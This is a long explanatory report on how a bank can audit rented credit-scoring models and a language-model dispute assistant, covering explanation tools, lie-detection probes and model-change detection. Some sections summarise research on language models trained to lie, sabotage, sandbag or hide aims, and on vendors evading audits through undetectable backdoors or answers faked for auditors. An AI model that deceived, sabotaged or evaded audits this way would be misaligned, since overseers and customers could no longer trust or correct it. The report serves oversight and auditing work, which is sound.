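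Lenders with complex models usually use explanation tools to find the reasons for their decisions. One common tool, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, estimates each factor's average contribution to the score across different combinations of factors. Both can work with black-box access, so a bank could run them on a vendor's model if it could afford the requests.

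In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), Blattner and Spiess tested such tools on lending models. The two Stanford professors worked with FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, with funding from JPMorgan Chase and others. Seven technology companies applied their own tools to the same set of models, and the researchers also tested free tools. The four main models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network that used hundreds of variables. The researchers trained them on a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017.

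Nobody knew the true reasons for a rejection, so the researchers could not compare a tool's answers with them. Instead, they checked whether other applicants with similar values on the factors the tool named were also likely to be rejected. They also improved those factors and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell, compared with improving factors picked at random or factors closely correlated with the named ones.

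Some tools passed these tests reliably, even on complex models, while others did no better than the randomly chosen factors. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models, so a lender's choice of tool matters most for those models, where it is also hardest to check. The better tools mostly agreed with each other, especially once the researchers grouped related factors, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late.

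These results contradict the strongest reading of Rudin's argument, since an imperfect explanation can still identify factors that matter. But they do not show that any tool is accurate enough for a refusal letter. The data provider had masked the variables' descriptions, so the researchers could not test how well the tools' output translates into reasons an applicant would understand. They also did not test models that are readable from the start, which Rudin prefers.

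Lenders also could not learn how to fix a disparity by finding its causes. When the researchers dropped the few variables that companies had blamed for a gap between groups, fairness barely improved and predictions became much less accurate. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better.

A vendor could also deliberately build a model that makes these tools give misleading explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built biased models that could distinguish real applicants from the artificial ones LIME and SHAP create to test a model. The models based decisions about real people on a sensitive characteristic such as race or gender, but used a harmless factor for the artificial applicants, so the tools often reported the harmless factor as the reason for the models' decisions.

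The bank can adapt Blattner and Spiess's test to check the vendor's reason codes. It could take 500 declined applicants, change the factor named in each one's first code to a value typical of approved applicants, and measure how much the score rises. It would then repeat the test with a factor chosen at random. If changing the named factors raises scores no more than changing the random ones, the bank should not put those codes in its letters. A good result would be reassuring, but it would not prove that every letter is right. For example, a code chosen from the model's average behaviour could omit time at address for an applicant with only one credit card, even if time at address was the main reason she was refused.

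### Models with downloadable weights

A points table cannot process a customer's written complaint, but the bank can still avoid a model it cannot inspect by choosing a language model whose developer publishes the weights. The bank, or an expert it hires, then has white-box access without needing anyone's permission. The expert could retrain a copy on 500 past disputes from customers who write imperfect English, each labeled with the correct outcome. If the copy then handles new disputes well, better training examples might solve the problem. If it still fails, the bank has a reason to look for another model. The expert could also measure how much retraining it takes to make the model approve obvious fraud.

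Most developers that publish a model's weights do not publish its training data, though a few do, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models. Without the data, the bank can't tell which kinds of customers' writing the model learned from, or reliably rule out that the data included the test questions.

The reasons for the model's behaviour also stay largely hidden. An expert can look up any of its billions of weights and still not know why it rejected a claim. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is either secret or too complex for people to understand, and downloadable weights remove only the secrecy.

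The bank also has to run the machines, build the surrounding software and fix faults, which a vendor would otherwise do, and the model's licence usually disclaims all liability. If a vendor builds the assistant on a downloadable model instead, the bank's expert can inspect the original model, but not the vendor's fine-tuning and filters unless the vendor shares them.

### Language, small firms and lost accuracy

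Rudin's claim about accuracy applies to structured data, so it gives the bank little reason to expect a readable substitute for the dispute assistant. The bank could still make part of the process readable. A language model might extract a few facts from the complaint, such as the date, the merchant and whether the customer still has her card. A short list of written rules would then produce a recommendation to refund or reject. Staff could check each extracted fact against her message, and the bank could give her the rule as its reason. But the model might still misread her English, and the rules would leave out any fact the designers had not thought of.

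Another objection is that small firms cannot build their own models. Suppose a bank makes 1,200 loans a year and 3% of them default, or 36 loans. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten defaults per factor, so a five-factor score would need 50, or about 17 months of lending, plus the time it takes for loans to go bad. That is feasible, but the points given to each factor would be imprecise, and the score would not account for recessions the bank had not lived through. Several banks could pool their records, or a vendor could sell a score that the bank can read.

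Vendors have little reason to sell a readable model. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers could copy its formula, and Rudin sees public policy as the only solution. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A bank could already ask the vendor of its scoring model for that comparison.

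The comparison matters because refusing a better model also harms people. Blattner and Spiess point out that a more accurate model can identify more applicants who would repay, and spare others loans they cannot afford. Suppose the vendor's score would let the bank approve 200 more of every 10,000 applicants without more defaults. If the bank refuses to use it, those 200 people don't get loans, and a letter clearly explaining why does little to make up for that. Small losses of accuracy can also cost lenders money, as Upstart's monitors estimated.

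If the vendor will not supply the comparison, the bank can fit a readable score to its older loans and test both scores on newer ones. This test is somewhat unfair to the vendor, because the bank has no repayment records for applicants it declined because of the vendor's score. A readable score that matches the vendor's on approved loans might therefore do worse on the full range of applicants. The bank could reduce this problem by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and accepting the extra defaults.

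## Can testing from outside find the faults that matter?

O'Neil trusts tests of a model's results, while Casper and colleagues want auditors to see inside the model. Later experiments help to judge between these views, and the answer depends on the fault. With enough queries, an outside tester can measure how differently a model treats two groups and can find large errors in a model such as a credit score. Lies and hidden aims are harder to find, and no practical amount of querying can rule out a flaw that the model's maker has deliberately concealed. Most audits have these limits because third-party evaluators typically still have only black-box access, according to Brundage and colleagues.

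### Measuring what access adds

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. Their auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, which learned each audit task from examples with known answers. They increased the probe's computing power by adding parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

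The researchers gave the probe access to progressively more of the model under audit. At first, the probe received only the model's output. It then also received the raw score or word probabilities behind that output. A neural network computes its output in a series of layers, and the researchers next added the values inside those layers, beginning with the layer nearest the output.

| | Gap between groups | Swapped answers | Lies |
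|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's question | How far apart are the model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different query? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Deepest access | Three internal layers | Three internal layers | Six internal layers |
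| Number of queries | From 4 up to 100 for each estimate | At most 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "decline". The researchers trained these classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, and for the first task they deliberately made some fairer than others.

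### Gaps between groups

The number of queries affected the accuracy of estimated gaps between groups much more than the depth of access did. With a moderately large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, but deeper access by only 1 to 3. With 100 queries and a large probe, an auditor who saw only the decisions was already quite accurate and gained little from seeing the layers.

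This is probably because a gap between groups is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor needs only those outputs, and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

This supports O'Neil's view of products like the credit score. A bank that worries about unequal approval rates should probably ask its vendor for free test queries, or pool records with other banks, before it asks to see the formula. Measuring the gap will still be harder for the bank than it was in the probe, where each person's group was known, because lenders usually have to estimate this. Measuring a gap also doesn't show whether a fairer model is possible, and Upstart's monitors needed deeper access to find that out.

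### Swapped answers

For the second task, the researchers imagined a developer who dishonestly answers one query with the model's response to another. For example, the bank asks about one applicant and receives the result for someone else. To make the swap hard to notice, the researchers chose substitutes who were similar to the original person and whose results had about the same confidence but the opposite classification.

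Auditors who saw only the decision did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters they had, because a bare "approve" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to. As in the studies of the sepsis model, the researchers measured success by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Giving the probe the raw score raised the average AUC from 0.50 to 0.58, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it to 0.64. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details about the applicant that later layers lose. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

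A bank with several years of decisions from one vendor has an advantage over this probe. The probe classified answers one at a time, from models that were new to it. To do better than chance from decisions alone, it would have needed to learn how each model normally behaves. The bank could try to learn that from its records, and might notice an answer that doesn't fit. It could also ask for the raw score, which reveals much less about the vendor's formula than the layers do.

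### Lies by language models

For the third task, the probes learned from a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asked a language model whether a statement was true, and the model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

The table shows the average AUC for several combinations of resources. The last column shows roughly what each AUC would mean in practice, assuming that the probe's suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for lies and one for honest replies.

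| What the auditor had | AUC | Lies caught if 5% of honest replies are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 | 57% |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 | 63% |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 | 90% |
| 3,000 transcripts, all six layers | 0.99 | 95% |
| The same, on new kinds of lie | 0.67 | 15% |

An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's layers did slightly worse than one with 100 transcripts and access to a single layer. That layer, the one nearest the output, raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A vendor could provide most of the benefit of deep access by exposing just that layer. But the benefit varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, the AUC was 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma, so an access rule that suits one model may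 not suit another.

The last row matters most to a buyer. Goyal and colleagues tried their probes on three other kinds of lie, including a model denying that it knew something after the user had stated a harmful purpose. The average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Probes with access to a model's layers usually became slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie when trained on more transcripts. They may have learned to detect an instruction to lie, which would not help when a model lies for another reason.

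A bank that wanted a lie detector for its dispute assistant would need labelled examples of the assistant's lies. It is unlikely to have examples of the lies it most wants to catch, such as telling a customer she has no right to appeal. For such lies, deeper access would not be a reliable substitute for checking the assistant's statements against the facts.

The study's results for five-input classifiers also may not carry over to a real credit score, which may use hundreds of inputs. Many of the comparisons use the best of 64 runs, so a typical audit with the same resources would do somewhat worse, although a cleverer method might do better. The probes could not adapt to earlier answers. The experiment covered only a model's outputs and internal values, so it does not show what auditors would gain from the training data, documents and interviews that Casper and colleagues also want them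 to have.

### Large errors in a scoring model

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) gives more evidence on models that resemble a credit score. Liu and Yang used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models to predict who would die or become dependent on others, based on 25 facts about each patient, such as age and blood pressure. They then made 24 copies, each with one planted error. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point.

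The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could send invented patients to each model and see the predictions, but could not see which models were faulty. It audited every model three times and found the planted error in 69 of 72 attempts, typically in about 15 minutes. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect.

This is encouraging for a bank that cannot test every combination of inputs by hand. The auditor also described the behaviour of two neural networks almost equally well with and without seeing their weights.

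But the auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. It reported 1,132 problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed a test they had set in advance. Most of these were real but small, while about 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. The auditor also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted error. When it did find a planted error, though, it nearly always listed that error first. The bank could start at the top of such a list and check each item with a few more queries.

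The planted errors were also large. An underestimate of that size would make a 10% risk look like 4%. The researchers had told the auditor which three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written for those three found all 24 errors. Neither result shows how well an auditor would do with a kind of error nobody had thought of.

An outsider who describes a model correctly may still not know whether the model is right. Liu and Yang asked the auditor to list surprising patterns in the models without planted errors, then checked those patterns against patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% of the patterns held, compared with 6% of patterns picked at random. Similarly, a bank could learn through queries that a credit score penalises people who moved house recently, but it would need repayment records to learn whether those people default more often.

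### Hidden aims

A language model can also learn an aim that it does not reveal when asked. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue such an aim and challenged four teams to find it. The aim was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training in ways the designers did not intend. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

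This game is limited evidence for giving auditors deeper access, though people often cite it for that. It was a single game with one model, and only one team had to work from outside. It also doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the training data helped more.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating the game with AI agents in place of the human teams. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal values and for searching its training data were both key to winning. However, the researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so these rates may overstate the agents' ability.

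Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on many more models and found weaker support for internal access. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or quietly favouring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model with different tools and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

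The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI to write a wide variety of prompts and collected the responses. Tools that read or altered internal values raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. The investigator often followed false leads from these tools, or saw a useful clue and failed to work out what it meant.

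The two sets of results are compatible. In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, the investigator had no tool for searching the training data, which had been so useful in the earlier game. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of internal values. The results suggest that a vendor's training records may be more useful to a buyer than its weights, though nobody has tested this directly. A bank might also do worse than these figures imply, because the best tools need more control over a model's input than a chat window gives, and the bank can reach the language model behind its dispute assistant only through the vendor's software.

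Whether outside testing finds a fault seems to depend heavily on whether the model conceals it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but did not train them to hide it. A researcher who received these and two harmless models sorted all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated tester. The tester's own report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The tester had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured them. A bank's reviewers should therefore read the assistant's most suspicious conversations as well as its average scores.

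*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) asked auditors which of five models were hiding their abilities. The auditors classified one model correctly at first, and two after they could also train the models.

In all these games, researchers implanted the fault. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that a tool that helps find implanted behaviours may not help with those that arise naturally. A vendor's assistant is more likely to have a fault that nobody intended or tried to hide. Such a fault might be easier to find because the model wasn't trained to deny it, or harder because it shows up less clearly.

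### Planted flaws that no outside test can find

The strongest argument against relying on outside tests is a mathematical proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays another company to train its loan model. The company returns a model that does well on all the bank's tests but contains a backdoor. The company can then sell any applicant a tiny change to her application that guarantees approval, such as new last digits for the amount she requests.

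Only someone with the secret key can make an application that triggers the backdoor. There are too many possible keys for anyone to find one by trying, so the bank could send the model applications for centuries without triggering it.

To state this precisely, let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h*′ the version with the backdoor. Let *T* be any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the length of the key. *T* may send as many queries as it has time for, and must then decide whether the model is "altered". Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can build *h*′ so that

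|Pr(*T* answers "altered" for *h*′) − Pr(*T* answers "altered" for *h*)| ≤ *ε*(*n*),

where *ε*(*n*) shrinks faster than 1/*n*^*c* for every fixed *c*. With a long enough key, then, the test is practically as likely to accuse the honest model as the altered one.

The proof covers every method of training a model. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which rest on the same assumption. Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.

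This theorem means that no bank, auditor or regulator with black-box access can certify that a model contains no backdoor. It does not show that any vendor has planted one, or that outside tests miss ordinary faults. If a score misjudges self-employed people, the bank's records will include ordinary applicants it misjudged. The backdoor leaves the model's treatment of ordinary applicants unchanged, so the bank's figures for default rates and approval gaps remain valid until someone uses the key. If the dishonest company sold many approvals to people who could not repay, the bank would eventually see unexpected defaults.

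Inside access helps but does not fully solve the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who can read the model, so an expert might notice a component with no obvious purpose. They also prove that a trainer can hide a different backdoor even from an expert who has the full model and its training data. That proof covers only certain simple kinds of neural network and does not cover the way companies train large language models. It also needs stronger assumptions, including that some problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

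A buyer can reduce the danger without finding the backdoor. The bank could add small random changes to an application, score it several times and average the results, so that no tiny change can decide the outcome. This needs only black-box access, but it works only if the random changes are larger than the ones used to trigger the backdoor, and larger changes make the score less accurate. A buyer can also have the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure, including where its random numbers came from. This suits a company that only supplies computers, but is much harder to apply to a vendor that the bank pays for its expertise.

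A backdoor is harder to hide if an outsider planted it by slipping bad examples into the vendor's training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels on training examples cannot hide a backdoor from an investigator who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If training can teach the model which inputs should trigger the bad behaviour, the investigator can use the same training to learn the same rule. Collecting enough examples may be difficult, and the bank has no weights, so it would depend on the vendor or an inside auditor to investigate. The proof also does not cover backdoors planted by the vendor itself, which can alter the weights directly.

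### Vendors that behave well only when audited

A dishonest vendor may not need cryptography to hide a fault if it can tell when it is being audited. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who sees only the answers a vendor gives during an audit cannot detect a vendor that swaps in a fairer model for the audit. Suppose the auditor sends questions through a special interface and passes any model whose answers meet a fairness threshold. If the vendor's real model would pass, the vendor returns its real answers. If not, it returns the answers of a fairer model that it keeps for audits. The auditor sees passing answers in both cases, and the false answers can be as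 consistent with each other as real ones. A pass therefore shows only that the answers given through the interface are fair, and customers may be getting decisions from a different model.

The vendor might not need a second model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates how few answers the vendor would have to change. In the earlier example, each group had 5,000 applicants, and the approval rates were 62% and 55%. By changing 250 refusals in the second group to approvals, or 2.5% of all 10,000 answers, the vendor would raise that group's rate to 60% and shrink the gap from 7 points to 2.

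An auditor can look for such changes by including questions to which it already knows the model's real answers, sometimes called canaries. If the vendor changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries has a chance *q* of actually being among the questions, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

In the example, *m*/*n* is 0.025. If every canary is present, an audit with 20 canaries would catch the vendor about 40% of the time, and one with 100 would do so about 92% of the time. The same paper proposes a way of asking questions that stops the vendor from tailoring its changes to the audit. The vendor would then have to change many more answers to be confident of hiding the gap. Doing so would put a greater burden on the vendor and make detection more likely.

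*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes a stricter standard, called manipulation-proof auditing. It assumes that the vendor never contradicts an earlier answer, so that each answer rules out some of the models the vendor might be using. The audit succeeds if the models that remain are all about equally fair. That is, if the vendor switches from *h* to any other model *h*′ that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions, its fairness changes by less than a small amount *ε*:

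|*μ*(*h*′) − *μ*(*h*)| < *ε*.

A modest number of answers might achieve this for a five-factor points table, because few tables would fit them all. But a huge number of different large neural networks could fit the same answers and still differ in how they treat everyone else. The assumption about consistency is reasonable for a credit score, which should give the same applicant the same result until the vendor updates it. It is less suitable for the dispute assistant, because that system's answers can legitimately vary.

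These results describe what a dishonest vendor could do, but they don't show how many vendors cheat. Most have good reasons not to, since an employee might report it and a customer might sue. The results are more worrying for a regulator with a separate audit interface than for a buyer like the bank, which sends the vendor real applications every day and can mix invented applicants in with them. The bank can also resubmit old applications and compare the scores, allowing for any updates in between.

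The bank's other knowledge can also help it check whether the vendor is answering honestly. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) separates this question from whether the company's model is fair, and uses what the auditor already knows to help answer it. The paper considers the worst case for the auditor, in which the company sees all the questions before answering any. A bank could apply this approach using a simple score fitted to its own records. If the vendor's answers differ from that score much more for test applicants than for real ones, the bank should ask why.

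The dispute assistant is harder to test discreetly. A complaint invented by staff may not read like a real one, and a language model may detect a test even if its vendor has not arranged for it to. The bank can make its tests more realistic by reusing the wording of past customers' complaints, with names and account details changed.

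## Is the model that was tested the model in use?

The bank could test the dispute assistant thoroughly in March, and its customers could be using a different model by June. Vendors and model companies change rented models for ordinary business reasons. The bank might not notice, because it still sends requests to the same address and gets answers in the same format.

### Four ways a rented model can change

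The model company may update the model or replace it with a newer one under the same name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the assistant's vendor had been requesting the model by its older name, the bank's customers would have been switched to the new model that day, perhaps one that asks fewer questions before it rejects a claim.

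The company may also compress the model to save money, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the weights need and slightly alters the model's calculations. Clear-cut disputes would probably have the same outcome, but a claim that the model had favoured by 51 to 49 could be decided the other way.

A vendor can change a model's hidden instructions and filters without changing its weights. Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model in July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. The assistant's vendor might add an instruction to be wary of customers who have disputed a charge before. That could stop some fraud, but the assistant would also reject more customers who are honest and have had their card details stolen twice.

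Finally, a company may route some requests to another model, such as a cheaper one at busy times, so the treatment customers get could depend on when they write. Routing can also go wrong. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, mention infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

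The bank can check the credit score for changes by resubmitting old applications and comparing the results. If an update altered the scores of 1% of applicants, a monthly sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^500). The assistant's answers vary even when its model has not changed, so the bank needs a statistical test to detect a change in the model.

### An audit repeated a year later

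In New York City, employers can rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year. Facchini's study suggests this may be too long for a rented language model. In September 2025, the study tested how much four models would invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired, and the study's platform no longer offered a third model in the same way.

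The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, and Facchini sent it identical prompts. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its preference for founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared. Chance could not easily explain the overall pattern of changes (p = 0.005), although no single change passed the strictest test. The first round's records also don't include which model the server reported using.

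Replacement models can differ more. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's older model gave more money to graduates of elite schools. Its successor favored these graduates mainly by funding them more often. The gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in amounts shrank by two-thirds. An auditor who looked only at amounts would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

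Models from five companies favored elite graduates in all 16 runs of the experiment, so an old audit is still a good guide to what the bank should test, even when its figures are out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds.

### Testing for a change from outside

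Suppose the bank keeps a complaint that is hard for the assistant to decide, and sends it to the assistant ten times on 1 March and ten times on 1 June.

| | Refund | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 8 | 2 |
| 1 June | 3 | 7 |

If the assistant has not changed, the dates don't matter, and the bank can split the 20 answers at random into two groups of ten to see what chance would produce. There are 184,756 ways to do this. In 12,892 of them, or 7%, the two groups' refund counts differ by five or more. A bank that tolerates a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore not conclude that the assistant had changed. With 20 answers on each date and the same proportions (16 refunds, then 6), chance would produce a difference of ten or more only 0.4% of the time.

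This method is called a permutation test. The 5% risk applies each time the bank runs it, so a bank that tests every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^12). A threshold of 1% reduces that to 11%, but the bank will then miss more real changes.

The next table shows roughly how large a change the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting. The figures are for an assistant that recommended refunds half the time on the first date and a bank that kept the 5% threshold.

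| Answers on each date | Change in refund rate the bank could detect |
|---|---|
| 20 | 40 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points |

Partial routing, where the vendor sends only some requests to a different model, is hard to catch this way. If one request in ten goes to a model whose refund rate is 40 points lower, the overall rate falls by only 4 points, and the bank would need about 2,500 answers on each date to detect the drop.

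The bank can save queries by choosing borderline complaints. It would need about 25 times as many answers to notice a small shift in the model's preference on a complaint that gets a refund 99% of the time as on one that gets a refund half the time. Chauvin and colleagues take this idea to its limit by setting the model's randomness as low as possible and looking for prompts on which two possible first words are practically tied. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same word.

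The method sends five such prompts three times each. For any one prompt, three answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the method averages over the prompts and counts only changes that last at least four days. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for each service. The bank might not be able to copy this method exactly, because the vendor's software may not let the bank control the randomness.

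It should also use many different complaints. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model in which one measured bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, a change that a single average could have hidden.

Counting recommendations ignores the rest of each answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole texts instead. They score how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which the texts match, and then calculate

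*D* = (average likeness of two March answers) + (average likeness of two June answers) − 2 × (average likeness of a March and a June answer).

In the example with ten answers, the likeness is 1 if two recommendations match and 0 if they don't. Two March answers picked at random match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), two June answers 58%, and a March and a June answer 38%. *D* is therefore 0.68 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.38, or 0.50. *D* would be close to zero if nothing had changed, and the bank can set the threshold by shuffling, as before. With about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected compression or a hidden watermark 77% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

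### Changes found in commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes these models' weights, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven of the services gave detectably different answers from the originals. Some of these services' answers differed more than those of a completely different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar.

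Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 services for changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first words of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 (15%) of the services. All but three of the changes affected models with downloadable weights, and none occurred on the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. Two of the companies they contacted said they could not share details. The method needs grey-box access, which was provided by only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for rented models.

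In the later study of tied prompts, 8 of 53 services (also 15%) changed within 23 days. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

Unofficial resellers did worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services that claimed to pass requests on to well-known models, and 11 failed an identity check. In a trial on services whose models the researchers knew, the check wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. Services that passed could still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through three resellers that had passed the check for that model. The bank should therefore ask whether the assistant's vendor buys its language model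 directly.

These percentages don't describe the whole market, because three of the studies concentrated on models with downloadable weights or inexpensive services, and the fourth on resellers. A detected difference may also be harmless, because the host may only have changed a setting.

Newer tests try to distinguish substitution from harmless changes. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. A changed setting tends to shift all the scores together, whereas sending some requests to another model produces a few very surprising answers. When a service sent 10% of 200 requests to the main substitute, the test had a 33% to 100% chance of catching it, depending on the model and the type of request. It never caught one substitute, an older version of the same model, in requests resembling ordinary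 use. The tester also needs the advertised model's weights.

A tester can compare a reseller's version of a closed model with the official service. *KBF* (2026) does this by checking which facts each model can correctly state. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and flagged none of 16 honest services. Testing GPT-6 Astra this way cost about 67 cents. *AgentProv* (2026) instead identifies a model by the tools it chooses for a task. This may suit the dispute assistant, which chooses when to look up a transaction and when to ask a question.

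Compression is harder to detect. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell compressed models' answers from the originals', but the classifiers did no better than guessing. The bank reaches the language model only through the vendor's software, so it can detect that the assistant has changed but usually not which company changed it.

### Proving which model ran

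A vendor could instead prove which model it used. The three main methods differ greatly in cost and in how much trust they still require.

The simplest way to check this is to publish a hash of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight produces a different string. An auditor who tests the model calculates its hash and prints it in the audit report. The vendor then publishes the hash of the model it uses, so that customers can compare the two. Nobody can work out a large model's weights from the hash. A simple credit-scoring model needs more care, because a competitor could try likely points tables until one produced the published hash. The vendor can prevent this by adding a long secret number to the file before hashing it.

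Hashing takes little computation, but it doesn't show that the vendor uses the hashed file. Secure hardware can help. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. When the vendor starts the service, the chip records hashes of the software, and that software can record the hash of the weights it loads. To make sure the signature is new, the bank sends a random number for the chip to sign together with the hashes. The bank checks the signature with the manufacturer and compares the hashes with those in the audit report. It then sends customers' messages over a connection encrypted so that only the approved software can read them.

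In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, and the largest model they tested, with 70 billion parameters, by almost nothing. But the vendor or its cloud host has physical access to the machine, which can be used to defeat the protection. In 2025, other researchers announced TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract signing keys from servers with Intel's secure processors. An attacker with those keys can forge the signed statements about what the server is running.

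A zero-knowledge proof does not rely on the chip. The vendor publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the vendor then produces a mathematical proof that those weights produce that answer from the customer's message. The bank can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. Producing a proof is slow. Gao and colleagues report that in 2022, proving one prediction by a small image classifier took 41 minutes. zkLLM, a 2024 system that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues describe, took several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models in Facchini's study, has 671 billion.

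| Method | Cost | Largest model in these examples | What the bank must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Minutes of computing for each version | No practical limit | That the vendor runs the file it hashed |
| Secure hardware | Under 7% slower for most requests (2024) | 70 billion parameters | The chip's manufacturer, the approved software, and whoever can touch the machine |
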